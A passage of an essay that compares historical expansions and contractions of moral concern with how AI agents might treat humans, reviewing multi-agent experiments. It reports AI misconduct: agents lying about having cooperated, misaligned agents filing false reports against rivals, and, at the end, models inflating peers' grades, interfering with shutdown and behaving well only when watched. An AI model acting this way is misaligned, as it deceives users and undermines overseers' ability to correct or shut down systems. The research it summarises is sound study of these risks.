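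Animals could not testify, so someone else had to notice the cruelty and report it. Martin brought prosecutions himself. In 1824 he and others founded the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. The society hired inspectors to watch markets and streets, and it took 63 offenders to court in its first year. Two of the founders, William Wilberforce and Thomas Fowell Buxton, were leading opponents of slavery. Manoli and Pauketat treat the way anti-slavery activists took up animal protection as an example of moral spillover, in which concern for one group transfers to another. The society received royal patronage and, in 1840, the right to call itself "Royal". By then, kindness to animals had become a mark of respectability.

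The penalty fell mostly on drovers and carters, who had little standing to lose. Gentlemen could still hunt foxes with dogs, which Parliament did not ban in England and Wales until 2004. Outsiders with no voice can gain protection, but here they gained it first against people the lawmakers didn't depend on. An agent registry might similarly punish small sellers' agents for cheating humans while ignoring the same conduct by the largest platforms.

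### Black citizens in the American South

For a few years after the Civil War, a white Southerner could go to prison for attacking a Black citizen. The Fourteenth Amendment (1868) made Black Americans citizens, and the Fifteenth (1870) barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. In 1870 and 1871 Congress made it a federal crime to conspire to deny people these rights, and prosecutors won convictions against members of the Ku Klux Klan. About 2,000 Black men held public office during this period.

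This protection relied on officials and soldiers whom white Southerners did not control. On Easter Sunday 1873, a white militia in Colfax, Louisiana, killed dozens of Black men, many of whom had surrendered. Prosecutors charged almost 100 attackers but convicted only three. The Supreme Court threw out those convictions in *United States v. Cruikshank* (1876), partly because it held that the Fourteenth Amendment restrained states and not private individuals. In 1877 President Hayes withdrew the troops protecting the last Republican governments in the South.

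State politicians then wrote the exclusion into law. Mississippi's constitution of 1890 required voters to pay a poll tax and to read or interpret a passage of the constitution to an official's satisfaction, and other states followed. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904. The Supreme Court allowed segregation in *Plessy v. Ferguson* in 1896.

By then, killing a Black man brought so little disgrace that members of lynch mobs posed for photographs, which sold as postcards. The social penalty now fell on people who objected. In 1902 Andrew Sledd, a white professor at Emory College in Georgia, condemned lynching in the *Atlantic Monthly*, and the outcry forced him to resign.

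Black Southerners could still speak and organise. Ida B. Wells attacked lynching in her Memphis newspaper in 1892, and a mob destroyed its office. She took her evidence to Britain, a major buyer of Southern cotton, on lecture tours in 1893 and 1894. Like the photographer, she needed an audience whose disapproval the offenders had some reason to fear, but British disapproval was not enough to end lynching.

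Perceived threat explains part of this narrowing. Southern politicians warned of "Negro domination" and portrayed Black men as a danger to white women. But exclusion also gave landowners cheap labour and Democrats political office, and people who benefit from exclusion have a reason to support it even if they feel safe.

### German Jews in the 1930s

German Jews had had legal equality throughout the country since 1871. In 1933 they numbered about half a million, less than 1% of the population, and many had non-Jewish spouses, colleagues and customers. Most of these partners gave in to Nazi pressure, which makes German Jews a hard case for Hanson's argument that well-integrated groups are difficult to attack because their partners would suffer with them.

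On 1 April 1933, Nazi storm troopers stood outside Jewish shops and told customers to stay away, but many went in anyway. A law passed on 7 April removed most Jews from the civil service. President Hindenburg secured an exemption for front-line veterans, but he died in 1934 and the exemption ended the following year. The Nuremberg Laws of September 1935 stripped Jews of political rights and made it a crime for them to marry or have sex with non-Jewish Germans.

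People who dealt with Jews were soon shamed or punished. The names of those who shopped in Jewish stores appeared in Nazi Party newspapers and public display cases, and civil servants who shopped there risked their jobs. In the pogrom of 9–10 November 1938, rioters killed at least 91 people, and the government then fined the Jewish community one billion Reichsmarks. In October 1941, the government threatened anyone who showed friendship to Jews in public with up to three months in a concentration camp.

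Buchanan and Powell describe a manual that told teachers to instil the Golden Rule in their pupils but make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades". Germans could keep the moral rules they had grown up with and apply them to fewer people, much like Masuda's groups, which use one rule for members and another for outsiders. Propaganda also depicted Jews as rats and as a deadly bacillus. Buchanan and Powell see such language as indirect evidence of inclusive morality, since propagandists would not need to call people vermin if their audience did not already think that human beings deserved consideration.

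This case strongly supports their claim that belief in a threat can be enough. German unemployment fell from about six million in early 1933 to under one million in 1937, while persecution grew worse. But the claim makes the theory difficult to refute, because whoever wants to exclude a group will usually describe it as dangerous. To test the theory, a historian would have to check whether the belief in danger spread before the exclusion and for reasons other than a wish to exclude the group.

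### Factory farming

People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, most of them chickens. *The Moral Circle is not a Circle* argues that factory farming probably did not narrow the moral circle in the West, because farmed animals were already well outside it. Farmers found cheaper ways to raise animals whose suffering people had never given much weight, and the harm grew enormously without anyone needing to change their moral views. Harm to humans could grow in the same way if AI agents found more profitable ways to exploit people whose complaints they already ignored.

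Activists have published footage from inside farms and slaughterhouses for decades, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the lack of a penalty. Many American states also exempt customary farming practices from their cruelty statutes, so a farmer can legally keep a pig in conditions that might get a dog's owner arrested. Some states have targeted the people who expose these conditions. Iowa and Utah passed laws in 2012 against entering farms under false pretences to film them, though courts have since struck down much of this legislation.

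Buying meat is too common to damage anyone's reputation much, as the research on cruelty and character suggested. An observer who refused to deal with meat eaters would soon have few partners left. Most meat producers lose little standing either. A bank that lends to a poultry company, for example, checks its debts, not how crowded its sheds are.

The same public will sometimes support a rule that binds everyone. In 2018 about 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very tight confinement. Most shoppers could already have paid more for products from animals given more space, but did not. Manoli and Pauketat describe a similar gap between intention and action in research on the environment, where people who adopt one green habit often intend to adopt others and then don't. Voters also have another reason to act differently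 from shoppers, because their votes commit their competitors and neighbours to the same cost. Agents that cared a little about humans might likewise accept a registry rule against fraud that none of them would enforce alone.

### Which of these protections humans would have

A handful of famous cases cannot show how often moral concern widens or narrows. The insiders in all of them were also human, and may have shared an evolved fear of strangers and disease, or a capacity for sympathy, that AI agents lack. A single case can still refute a general claim. The German case shows that legal equality, education and close commercial ties do not guarantee a group's safety, and the Act of 1822 shows that a group can gain some protection without being able to speak or bargain.

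Humans also start from a stronger position than Equiano did, because they own the agents and write the laws, so they don't need to ask to be included. The cases where societies withdrew moral concern are the closer precedent, because Black Southerners and German Jews held rights that others then took away. Both groups could still describe what was happening to them, but they had first lost the protection of the courts and police, or had never controlled those institutions, and most of the insiders who might have helped were hostile, indifferent or afraid.

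In 2026 humans have most of what helped excluded people in the successful campaigns. The photographer can write a complaint that any agent can read in seconds, whereas Equiano had to find subscribers for a book. She can also join other sellers, hire a lawyer or vote. She may have the most trouble finding allies among the agents. Clarkson was free to side with enslaved people because he did not work for a planter, but the freight agent works for a company that wants the shop's business and could replace an agent that turned away too many customers on principle. However, a developer that wanted its agents to take human complaints seriously could retrain all of them in weeks, while Clarkson spent years persuading people one town at a time.

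The treatment of allies could also give early warning that moral concern is narrowing. Sledd lost his post for condemning lynching, and Germans risked theirs for shopping at Jewish-owned stores. In both cases, insiders punished one another for siding with the victims. The equivalent among agents would be a freight agent that refused the shop's business because of the fraud and then lost the trust of some other agents. People could look for this in the agents' records even if every agent professed concern for humans.

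If people lost the ability to make agents listen, they would be more like the carters' horses, which depended on inspectors to bring cases for them. A body like the inspectors' society could investigate complaints like the photographer's and enter its findings in the registries that agents consult. The society's inspectors succeeded partly because the magistrates who heard their cases did not owe their positions to the carters. Whoever decided what went into the registries would also need to be independent of the agents and their owners.

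## Experiments on how language-model agents judge and penalise one another

An entry about the lens in an agents' registry would hurt the purchasing agent only if other agents read it and acted on it. Experiments since 2024 suggest that language-model agents can sustain cooperation this way, though some models do it far better than others.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of 12 agents play a donation game in which the recipient received twice what the donor gave up and no pair met twice. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten such generations, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous, those built on Gemini 1.5 Flash improved only slightly, and those built on GPT-4o gave less and less. However, cooperation did not build up in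 two of the five Claude runs. Agents in those two runs gave away an average of 44% and 47% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 50% to 54% in the other three, so a small difference at the start may have decided the outcome.

Donors saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what the recipient's partner had given in the round before that, and so on for up to three rounds. This could help them distinguish players who had refused a generous partner from those who had refused a stingy one. When donors saw only one round, cooperation increased less among the Claude agents, and the small improvement among the Gemini agents disappeared. All three models are now old, and each group contained copies of a single model. Vallinder and Hughes end by asking how to build agents that cooperate when this benefits society but refuse to collude against people. Their game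 could not answer this because it included no people.

### How public reports make cooperation pay

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out when reports about past conduct make cooperation worthwhile, then tests whether language models behave accordingly. The agents alternate between donating and receiving, with a new partner each time. As before, a payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as the same payoff now.

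Suppose that every recipient truthfully tells the whole population what the donor did, and that agents help only those whom nobody has reported for refusing. A donor that keeps helping pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after, and so on. In total this is worth

−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c)/(1 − δ²).

A donor that refuses gets 0 now and 0 in every later round, because nobody will help it again. Cooperation is therefore sustainable if δ ≥ c/b. With c = 1 and b = 3, the next round must count for at least a third as much as the present one.

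If only the donor and the recipient know what happened, the donor's future partners will treat it the same whatever it does. Refusing saves the donor c and brings no later penalty, so even a patient agent does better by refusing, and the only stable outcome is for everyone to refuse. Cooperation also fails if the agents know which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to help in that round, so a good reputation is worthless in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

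Public reports make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it. If all the agents ignore the reports, none gains by being the first to help, so universal refusal is also stable.

To find out which outcome language models would reach, Zhu and colleagues tested eight models in groups of nine over 36 rounds. They set c = 1 and b = 5, so cooperation could be worthwhile only if δ was at least 0.2. They instructed each agent to maximise its own long-run payoff. In the version with reports, they also warned donors that the recipient would publish a permanent message about them. The recipient chose one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and could write anything, true or false. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs.

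| Model | No reports, δ = 0.99 | Public reports, δ = 0.99 | Public reports, known last round | Public reports, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chat models* | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| *Reasoning models* | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
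| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |

Agents can gain from helping only when there are public reports, the future matters and they know of no final round. DeepSeek's reasoning model and o4-mini almost always helped under those conditions and almost never did otherwise. GPT-4o Mini helped nearly every time when there were reports, even when it could not gain from helping. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are no less cooperative than chat models but respond more closely to incentives.

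The models don't divide as cleanly as that conclusion suggests. Kimi-K2, which they class as a reasoning model, still helped about half the time when the future barely counted. DeepSeek's chat model stopped helping when there was a known last round, just as its reasoning model did. Results for some models also varied greatly between runs. Qwen3's 69% had a standard error of 24 percentage points.

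The pattern still matters for the photographer, because if better reasoning makes agents more sensitive to what they stand to lose, it will make them more honest with people whose complaints reach their future partners and less honest with everyone else. The experiment may exaggerate this effect, because the prompts told the agents to care only about their own payoff. A shop could give its purchasing agent a less selfish instruction, and the agent's developer may have trained it to be honest anyway.

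### When the victim cannot report

In this game, only the recipient reports. A human recipient who cannot write to the agents' log is therefore like a recipient whose treatment stays private, even if the agents report one another's conduct perfectly. When selfishly instructed agents played without reports, six of the eight models never helped, which gives a rough idea of what she could expect from such agents.

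Even a small chance that the photographer's complaint would reach the log could deter a patient agent, as in the earlier model of the purchasing agent's choice. In this game, an agent that is about to donate can expect about 198 from continuing to cooperate when δ = 0.99, so it does better by helping if there is at least a 0.5% chance that others will learn of a refusal. When δ = 0.5, it can expect only 2, and the chance must be at least a third.

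The photographer would also need a reason to write the complaint. In the proof that public reports can sustain cooperation, reporting takes no effort, and a recipient gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth. If reporting took any effort, a recipient that cared only about its own payoff would stay silent. The photographer might still complain because she hopes for a refund or is angry, but many people would not bother over a smaller sum.

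The offender may have better access to the log than the victim. In another version of the game, donors could publish their own accounts alongside the recipients' reports. The rate of helping fell from 94% to 15% with LLaMA 4 Maverick, from 73% to 22% with Kimi-K2 and from 69% to 0% with Qwen3. Agents built on these models often refused to help and then claimed they had. One Qwen3 agent reasoned that future partners might be unsure which of two conflicting reports to believe. DeepSeek's reasoning model and o4-mini remained cooperative and almost always told the truth. In all these cases the recipient could at least contradict the donor. If the purchasing agent can tell other agents that the lens arrived broken but the photographer can't tell them anything, those agents won't know there is a dispute.

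Zhu and colleagues also built a market with six sellers and six buyers, in which sellers could save money by supplying poor goods and buyers could publish reviews. With DeepSeek's reasoning model, the share of high-quality goods rose from 11% without reviews to 99% with them. Customised purchases, which cost more and required more trust, rose from 8% to 95% of the total. With GPT-4o Mini, the share of high-quality goods rose only from 0% to 13%. People who buy from agents would have good reason to want such reviews. But the photographer was selling the lens, and sellers in this market could not review buyers.

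Agents also have to understand what a complaint means. When recipients could send only a 0 or a 1 and the researchers did not specify which was good, help among o4-mini agents fell from 98% to 20%. It returned to 99% when all the agents knew that 1 meant approval. Help among Qwen3 agents reached only 36% with this shared code, compared with 69% when recipients could explain themselves. Copying people's star ratings into an agents' registry might therefore achieve little unless agents agree on how to read them. A written account of the false refund could influence them more.

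### Which acts the models call bad

Once a report has reached other agents, they still have to judge the act. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to judge such acts in 43,200 short scenarios. In each one, a named donor helped or refused to help a named recipient who needed something such as money or food. The prompt specified whether the model already considered the recipient good or bad, and the model had to call the donor good or bad.

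When the recipient was good, every model except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping and condemned refusing. Most models also approved of helping a bad recipient but disagreed about refusing one, so their judgments fell between image scoring, which condemns every refusal, and simple standing, which excuses refusing a bad recipient. Claude 3.5 Haiku was consistently close to image scoring. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to stern judging, which condemns helping a bad recipient. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no clear rule when the recipient was bad.

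In most model families, newer and larger versions moved from image scoring towards simple standing. If that trend has continued, the victim's reputation will affect current models' judgements more. This would help a person whom the agents consider good, but not one with a bad reputation. The scenarios never included a recipient without a reputation, and the freight agent would probably see the photographer that way.

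Pires and colleagues then put the models' rules into a simulated population of 100 players, who copied whichever strategies paid best. Helping was worth five times its cost. When everyone shared one view of each player, donors helped in these proportions of encounters:

| Rule | Share of encounters in which donors helped |
|---|---|
| Stern judging | 96% |
| Simple standing | 75% |
| Image scoring | 51% |
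| Shunning | 24% |

Most of the models' rules produced cooperation rates between 50% and 75%. GPT-4o's rule was close to simple standing but did worse than that would suggest, because it sometimes approved of people who had refused to help a good recipient. Even occasional leniency of this kind can greatly reduce cooperation. When players formed their opinions privately, Llama 3.3 70B's rule went from the best of those compared to the worst, with almost no cooperation, while rules close to image scoring still performed moderately well. The simulation assumed that everybody consulted the same model. Agents built on different models might judge the same act differently, which would make their situation more like the one with private opinions.

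A developer could try to change the rule with an instruction. When the researchers told several models that their verdicts could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, all of them moved towards image scoring. That would suit the photographer, but image scoring is a poor way to maximise cooperation where reputations are public. Asking the models to imagine themselves as the donor had no consistent effect. Phi-4 became more forgiving of donors who refused to help bad recipients, while Llama 3.1 8B became harsher on donors who helped them.

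The verdicts also varied with the gender and region that people's names suggested, and varied more with the situation. A request for money to buy food produced more consistent judgments than a bare statement that someone needed help. So models' judgments depend on more than what happened and the recipient's reputation. However, all the people in these scenarios were human, so the experiment did not test whether a model would judge an agent the same way for wronging a person. The only wrong the donors did was refuse to help, and a model that excuses refusing a bad recipient might still condemn stealing from that recipient.

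An agent can act on others' judgements without sharing them. *The Reciprocity Gradient* describes a training method in which an agent estimates how others respond to reputations and uses those estimates to work out how its own acts will affect what it later receives. An agent whose only objective was its own payoff was placed in a population that judged by simple standing or stern judging. It learned whom to help and what to report about others, and it reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. Several standard training methods produced agents that behaved the same way towards everyone. The learner was not a language model, but the result suggests that a new agent could adapt to whatever rule is already in place, including one that ignores fraud against humans.

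### False reports against competitors

Agents that can report wrongdoing can also report innocent rivals. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested how often this happens in three simulated settings. In one, marketing agents compete for users' votes with posts about their products. In another, chatbots answer the same request and users choose the better answer. In the third, fishing companies share a lake, where overfishing can destroy the stock for everyone. The platform tells the agents to follow rules based on real policies, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and any agent can report another. At first, a single report permanently removed an agent.

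Half the agents were misaligned, meaning they did not reliably follow these rules. The researchers made some of them by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. They made others by telling agents to win at all costs, sometimes adding hints or explicit instructions to abuse the reporting system. A separate model judged which agents had broken the rules, and it agreed with a more expensive judge on 81% to 89% of the agents.

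The agents trained on bad advice and insecure code broke the rules more often than agents trained on good examples. In the marketing and chatbot settings, they also filed many false reports, and the platform removed compliant agents almost as fast as rule-breakers. Some of them reasoned explicitly that a report could eliminate a competitor, although nobody had trained them to reason this way. Training on more bad examples increased the number of false reports, but adding competitors made no clear difference.

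In the fishery, by contrast, these agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' incentives. For marketing agents and chatbots, removing an honest competitor frees as many users as removing a dishonest one. In the fishery, a company that overfishes harms the others more than one that fishes moderately does, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report the one that overfishes.

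Another possible explanation is that agents report more honestly when other agents are the victims. Overfishing hurts other agents, whereas deceptive posts and harmful answers mainly hurt users. This is untested, because the researchers did not vary the victim while keeping the rest of the setting fixed. The fishery also differed in other ways. For instance, every agent could see how much the others had caught, which may have made violations easier to identify. A better test would keep the fishery but have overfishing harm only people who live downstream.

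The behaviour of the misaligned agents instructed to win at all costs is also evidence against a simple explanation based on victims. These agents filed false reports at a high rate in the fishery too, and most of the companies were gone within three rounds.

Some results are encouraging for humans. The well-behaved agents generally reported violations honestly, including deceptive posts that hurt only users. They did not need to regard users as members of their group to do this, because the platform had told them the rules and asked them to report violations. The users, who were also simulated by a language model, could vote but not report anyone, so they depended on these agents to report violations that hurt them.

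A rule against exploiting humans could also be misused in this way. A carrier might accuse the freight agent of knowingly working for a shop that defrauds people, just to take the agent's customers. The accusation would be harder to disprove if the supposed victim had no way to say that the fraud never happened.

### Weighing a report by the reporter's record

Ye and Steinhardt tried several ways to keep the platform from removing innocent agents. The simplest was to have a small language model check each report before the platform acted on it. This helped in every case, but a false reporter could try again in the next round without penalty. A stricter version removed any agent whose report failed the check, which discouraged false reports but also removed agents that had made honest mistakes.

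A better approach was to keep a reliability score for each reporter. If v of an agent's past reports passed the check and f failed, its score is

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

A newcomer starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a total for the accused agent, and the platform runs a check only once that total reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is therefore enough to trigger a check, but it may take reports from several unreliable agents to do so.

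Under this formula, an agent can keep a decent score by mixing true reports with false ones. The researchers therefore made each false report cost more than the last. The first counts as k failures, the second as 2k, the third as 3k and so on. With k = 3, the scores compare as follows:

| Reporter's record | Each false report counts once | Escalating penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No reports yet | 0.67 | 0.67 |
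| 1 false | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 false | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 10 true, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| 6 true, 1 false | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The best system wrongly removed compliant agents at half the rate of the original system when both caught the same share of rule-breakers. To compare all the systems, Ye and Steinhardt plotted the share of rule-breakers that each had removed against the share of compliant agents it had removed by mistake. They divided the area under this curve by the area that random removals would give, so a score of 1 is no better than chance and higher is better. These are the scores for the agents trained on bad examples and for those told to win at all costs:

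| System | Marketing, trained | Chatbots, trained | Fishery, trained | Marketing, told to win | Chatbots, told to win | Fishery, told to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 1.97 | 2.18 | 0.81 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 3.38 | 5.07 | 1.24 |
| Check, and remove reporters who fail | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 1.73 | 3.87 | 1.62 |
| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 3.26 | 3.35 | 1.25 |
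| Reliability score with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 3.25 | 3.93 | 1.91 |

Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and misaligned agent that the researchers tested. Removing failed reporters worked well against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the system, but was worse than chance for the trained chatbots. Escalating penalties seem the safer choice when the platform's operators do not know what kind of misconduct to expect.

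This system would suit the photographer fairly well if she were allowed to use it. She would start with the same score as a new agent, so her first complaint would be enough to trigger a check. But a mistake would harm her more than it would a busy agent. With k = 3, one failed report would halve her score, and she would need six successful ones to restore it, which could take a lifetime if she rarely has anything to report. The platform could avoid this by letting people's scores recover over time. It would also have to stop agents from opening new accounts whenever their scores fell, which couldn't happen in the simulations because they used a fixed set of agents.

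The check may be harder in her case. In the simulations, the checking model could read the accused agent's recent actions, which would show a deceptive post or an excessive catch. The purchasing agent's record would contain only a polite message saying that the lens had arrived broken. To find out whether that was true, the platform would need evidence outside the record, such as photographs taken on delivery or the shop's later sale of the same lens in working order.

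## Experiments on whether language models treat humans as outsiders

The experiments on reputation among language-model agents did not compare human victims with agent victims. In a few other studies, models could favour AI systems over people. These studies measure how models divide points, whose writing they prefer and whom they protect, so the results are better evidence of how the purchasing agent might treat the photographer than of how the freight agent would judge the fraud.

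### Dividing points between two groups

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, used 64 agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to repeat a classic experiment on ingroup favouritism. They split the agents at random into two groups. Each agent then divided points between two others, knowing only which group each belonged to. The agent gained nothing from its choice, and the recipients did not learn who had made it, so concern for reputation cannot easily explain any favouritism.

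The agent chose one of 13 columns in a table. Lower-numbered columns gave more to the first recipient and less to the second, and column 7 gave both the same amount. When the recipients came from different groups, the member of the agent's own group was always first, so choosing a column below 7 favoured the agent's own group. In a second version, all 64 agents formed one group, and the researchers told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans.

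| What an outsider loses for each point an insider gains | Average column, other group are agents | Points at the nearest column (insider, outsider) | Average column, other group are humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 points | 4.67 | 4, −5 | 6.73 |
| About 1 point | 4.17 | 15, 9 | 6.72 |
| About half a point | 2.84 | 11, −10 | 6.95 |

When both recipients came from the same group, the averages were between 6.5 and 7.1, so the agents had no general preference for low-numbered columns. They favoured fellow members over other agents in all three tables, even when the outsider lost more than the insider gained. This favouritism grew as the agents made more choices, but it vanished when they believed the outsiders were human.

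The favouritism towards fellow members is unsurprising in a system trained on human writing. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 language models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models that had not been further trained as assistants, and some that had, favoured their own group and disparaged others. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents absorb this habit from human text, and that a separate norm about how to treat people suppresses it when the agents believe they are dealing with a human.

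That explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because the prompt told every agent that it was a pupil at a boarding school. One agent that gave 19 points to a fellow member and took 14 from an outsider explained that it wanted to support its "classmate". The agents may have been imitating schoolchildren, and the mention of humans may have interrupted the role-play or alerted the model that it was being tested for bias. GPT-4o Mini is also an old and rather unusual model, which kept helping in Zhu and colleagues' donation game even when it had nothing to gain.

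### Protection that depends on recognising a human

The agents had treated humans even-handedly, but favouritism returned in all three tables when Wang and colleagues led them to doubt that the other group was really human. The average column ranged from 6.5 in the mildest case to 2.2 in the most extreme, which was more biased than any average between two groups of agents. A safeguard that tied the agents' beliefs about identity to verified information brought the averages back to about 7.

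The photographer deals with the purchasing agent through a marketplace account, so the agent sees a username, some pictures and a few messages. It may have no good evidence that she is a person. If half of the accounts that claim to belong to humans belong to agents, the agent is right to doubt her claim. Agents would also have a reason to pose as humans if doing so got them better treatment, which would make the claim even less credible. An agent that profits from cheating also has little reason to find out whether the other party is human.

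The same problem arises later, when the freight agent reads about the fraud. The registry entry might record only that the shop's agent cheated account 4471. If the freight agent took harm to humans more seriously than harm to agents, the entry would need to record that the victim was human, and the freight agent would need to believe it. The marketplace could verify people's identities, though some sellers would object to providing identity documents.

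A rule that counted fraud equally whoever the victim was would avoid this difficulty, because nobody would have to prove whether they were human or AI. A common standard also prevented stable favouritism in Masuda's model. The results with GPT-4o Mini suggest that humans would lose little by giving up special treatment, because being recognised as human got them only an equal share of the points.

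### A taste for text written by models

Models might also disadvantage people without knowing who they are. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would choose an item more often if a model had described it. They collected 100 abstracts of scientific papers, 250 plot summaries of films and descriptions of 109 products from an online shop. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B then wrote their own versions.

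The same five models acted as shoppers or researchers. Each one saw a human-written and a model-written description of the same item, without being told which was which, and recommended one. Every pair appeared in both orders, because some models tend to pick whatever comes first. Human research assistants also chose between descriptions, to check whether the models' descriptions were simply better. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the model-written description.

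| Item | GPT-4's text, people choosing | GPT-4's text, models choosing | GPT-3.5's text, people choosing | GPT-3.5's text, models choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Models overwhelmingly preferred GPT-4's product advertisements, while people preferred the human-written ones. The gap between models and people was smaller for papers and films, and it disappeared for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

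In 2025, Yu published a letter in the same journal, *PNAS*, about the finding's broader implications for decision-making systems. Laurito and colleagues replied, discussing their datasets, their human judges and how to evaluate the bias in future. The human judges are probably the weakest part of the study. Only 13 assistants served as judges, with six for each kind of item, and the researchers themselves call this comparison preliminary. A larger group of ordinary shoppers might like GPT-4's advertisements more than these assistants did, but they would have to like them much more to close a gap of 53 percentage points.

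If current purchasing agents have the same preference, the photographer's listing could lose sales to a rival's because she wrote it herself. In a dispute, the freight agent might also find the purchasing agent's smooth account of a broken lens more convincing than her hurried complaint. The experiments did not test disputes, and judging which of two conflicting reports is true differs from choosing a film. Laurito and colleagues also leave open whether the models are biased against human prose itself or are reacting to signs of a writer's class, nationality or other social identity.

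### Whether the taste is for AI systems or for their style

A model that favours model-written text could be favouring itself, AI systems as a group, or a certain kind of prose. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested the first possibility by reanalysing 21,828 choices from the same experiment. The same five models wrote the texts and made the choices, so he could compare how often each model chose its own text with how often it chose the others', after allowing for differences in how attractive each model's text was and how strongly each model preferred model-written text.

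For products, models chose their own text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time. For papers, they chose their own text slightly less often than other models' text, and for films they chose it 5.4 percentage points more often. Across all three categories, the advantage of a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of pairing the five choosing models with the five writing models to see how easily chance could produce this advantage, and 17 of them gave one at least as large.

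An advantage of 5 points would almost certainly have shown up, but one of 3 points or less could have been missed. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and that the result bears on its business. But anyone can recompute his figures from the public data, and he does not dispute the original finding.

The reanalysis makes it unlikely that models strongly prefer their own writing, at least for the five tested, all now old. It doesn't rule out a preference for AI systems as a group, because models that recognised machine prose and favoured it out of loyalty to other machines would also rate one another's text about as highly as their own.

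Researchers can separate loyalty from style by changing only the name on a text. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) did this with passages in set literary styles and found that AI evaluators, like people, were biased in favour of the human label. The bias was about as large when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and it persisted when the label credited the text to an award-winning AI. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) similarly found that models gave the same texts lower scores under the names of language models than under human names.

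Models seem to favour model-written prose unless they are told who the author is, in which case they favour human authors. This fits a preference for a certain style, perhaps combined with a learned respect for human authorship, better than it fits the idea that models regard AI systems as their group. The division of points between agents and humans followed a similar pattern, since the agents treated people fairly when the researchers identified them as people.

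The photographer could then have a model rewrite her complaint in the style that models favor, and she could state clearly that she is human. These steps might work against each other if the polished complaint made her look like an agent. People who cannot pay for a good writing model would also be at a disadvantage, which Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax".

### Favouritism within families of models

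Evidence on newer models is mixed. *Same Text, Different Filename* found that judges generally gave higher scores to text from their own model family when the label was neutral, although a Claude Sonnet model scored its own family lower. Żatuchin reviews a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues in which 20 models judged pairs of equally good texts. Eight favoured their own text and nine preferred the other text. Other studies in his review found that judges favour models from their own family by 3 to 12 percentage points.

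If such effects carry over to disputes, agents might separate insiders from outsiders by developer. A freight agent built on the same family of models as the purchasing agent might find the purchasing agent's account slightly more persuasive than one from a rival developer's agent. A human would then be one outsider among many, and agents from different developers would share her interest in checks that do not depend on who is judging.

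Models may also simply favor AI as a subject. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for ranked advice on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first. When the researchers changed only a job's title to one related to AI, the models' salary estimates rose by about 10%. A model that overvalues AI jobs will not necessarily side with an AI agent against a photographer. But Trabelsi and colleagues also cite recent work by other researchers suggesting that models may prefer algorithmic agents to human experts. That preference would matter more when an agent has to choose whose account to trust.

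### Models that protect other models

Loyalty between models would threaten an honest reputation system more directly than taste would. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), eight models acted against their users' instructions in ways that protected another model from shutdown. They were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7.

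In the experiments, a model worked for a fictional company and had to grade another model's performance or look after the company's files. If it did its job properly, the company would shut the other model down. Nobody asked it to prevent this, and it was told only how the two had worked together in the past. Some models gave their peers undeserved grades, interfered with the shutdown or followed instructions only when they expected people to be watching.

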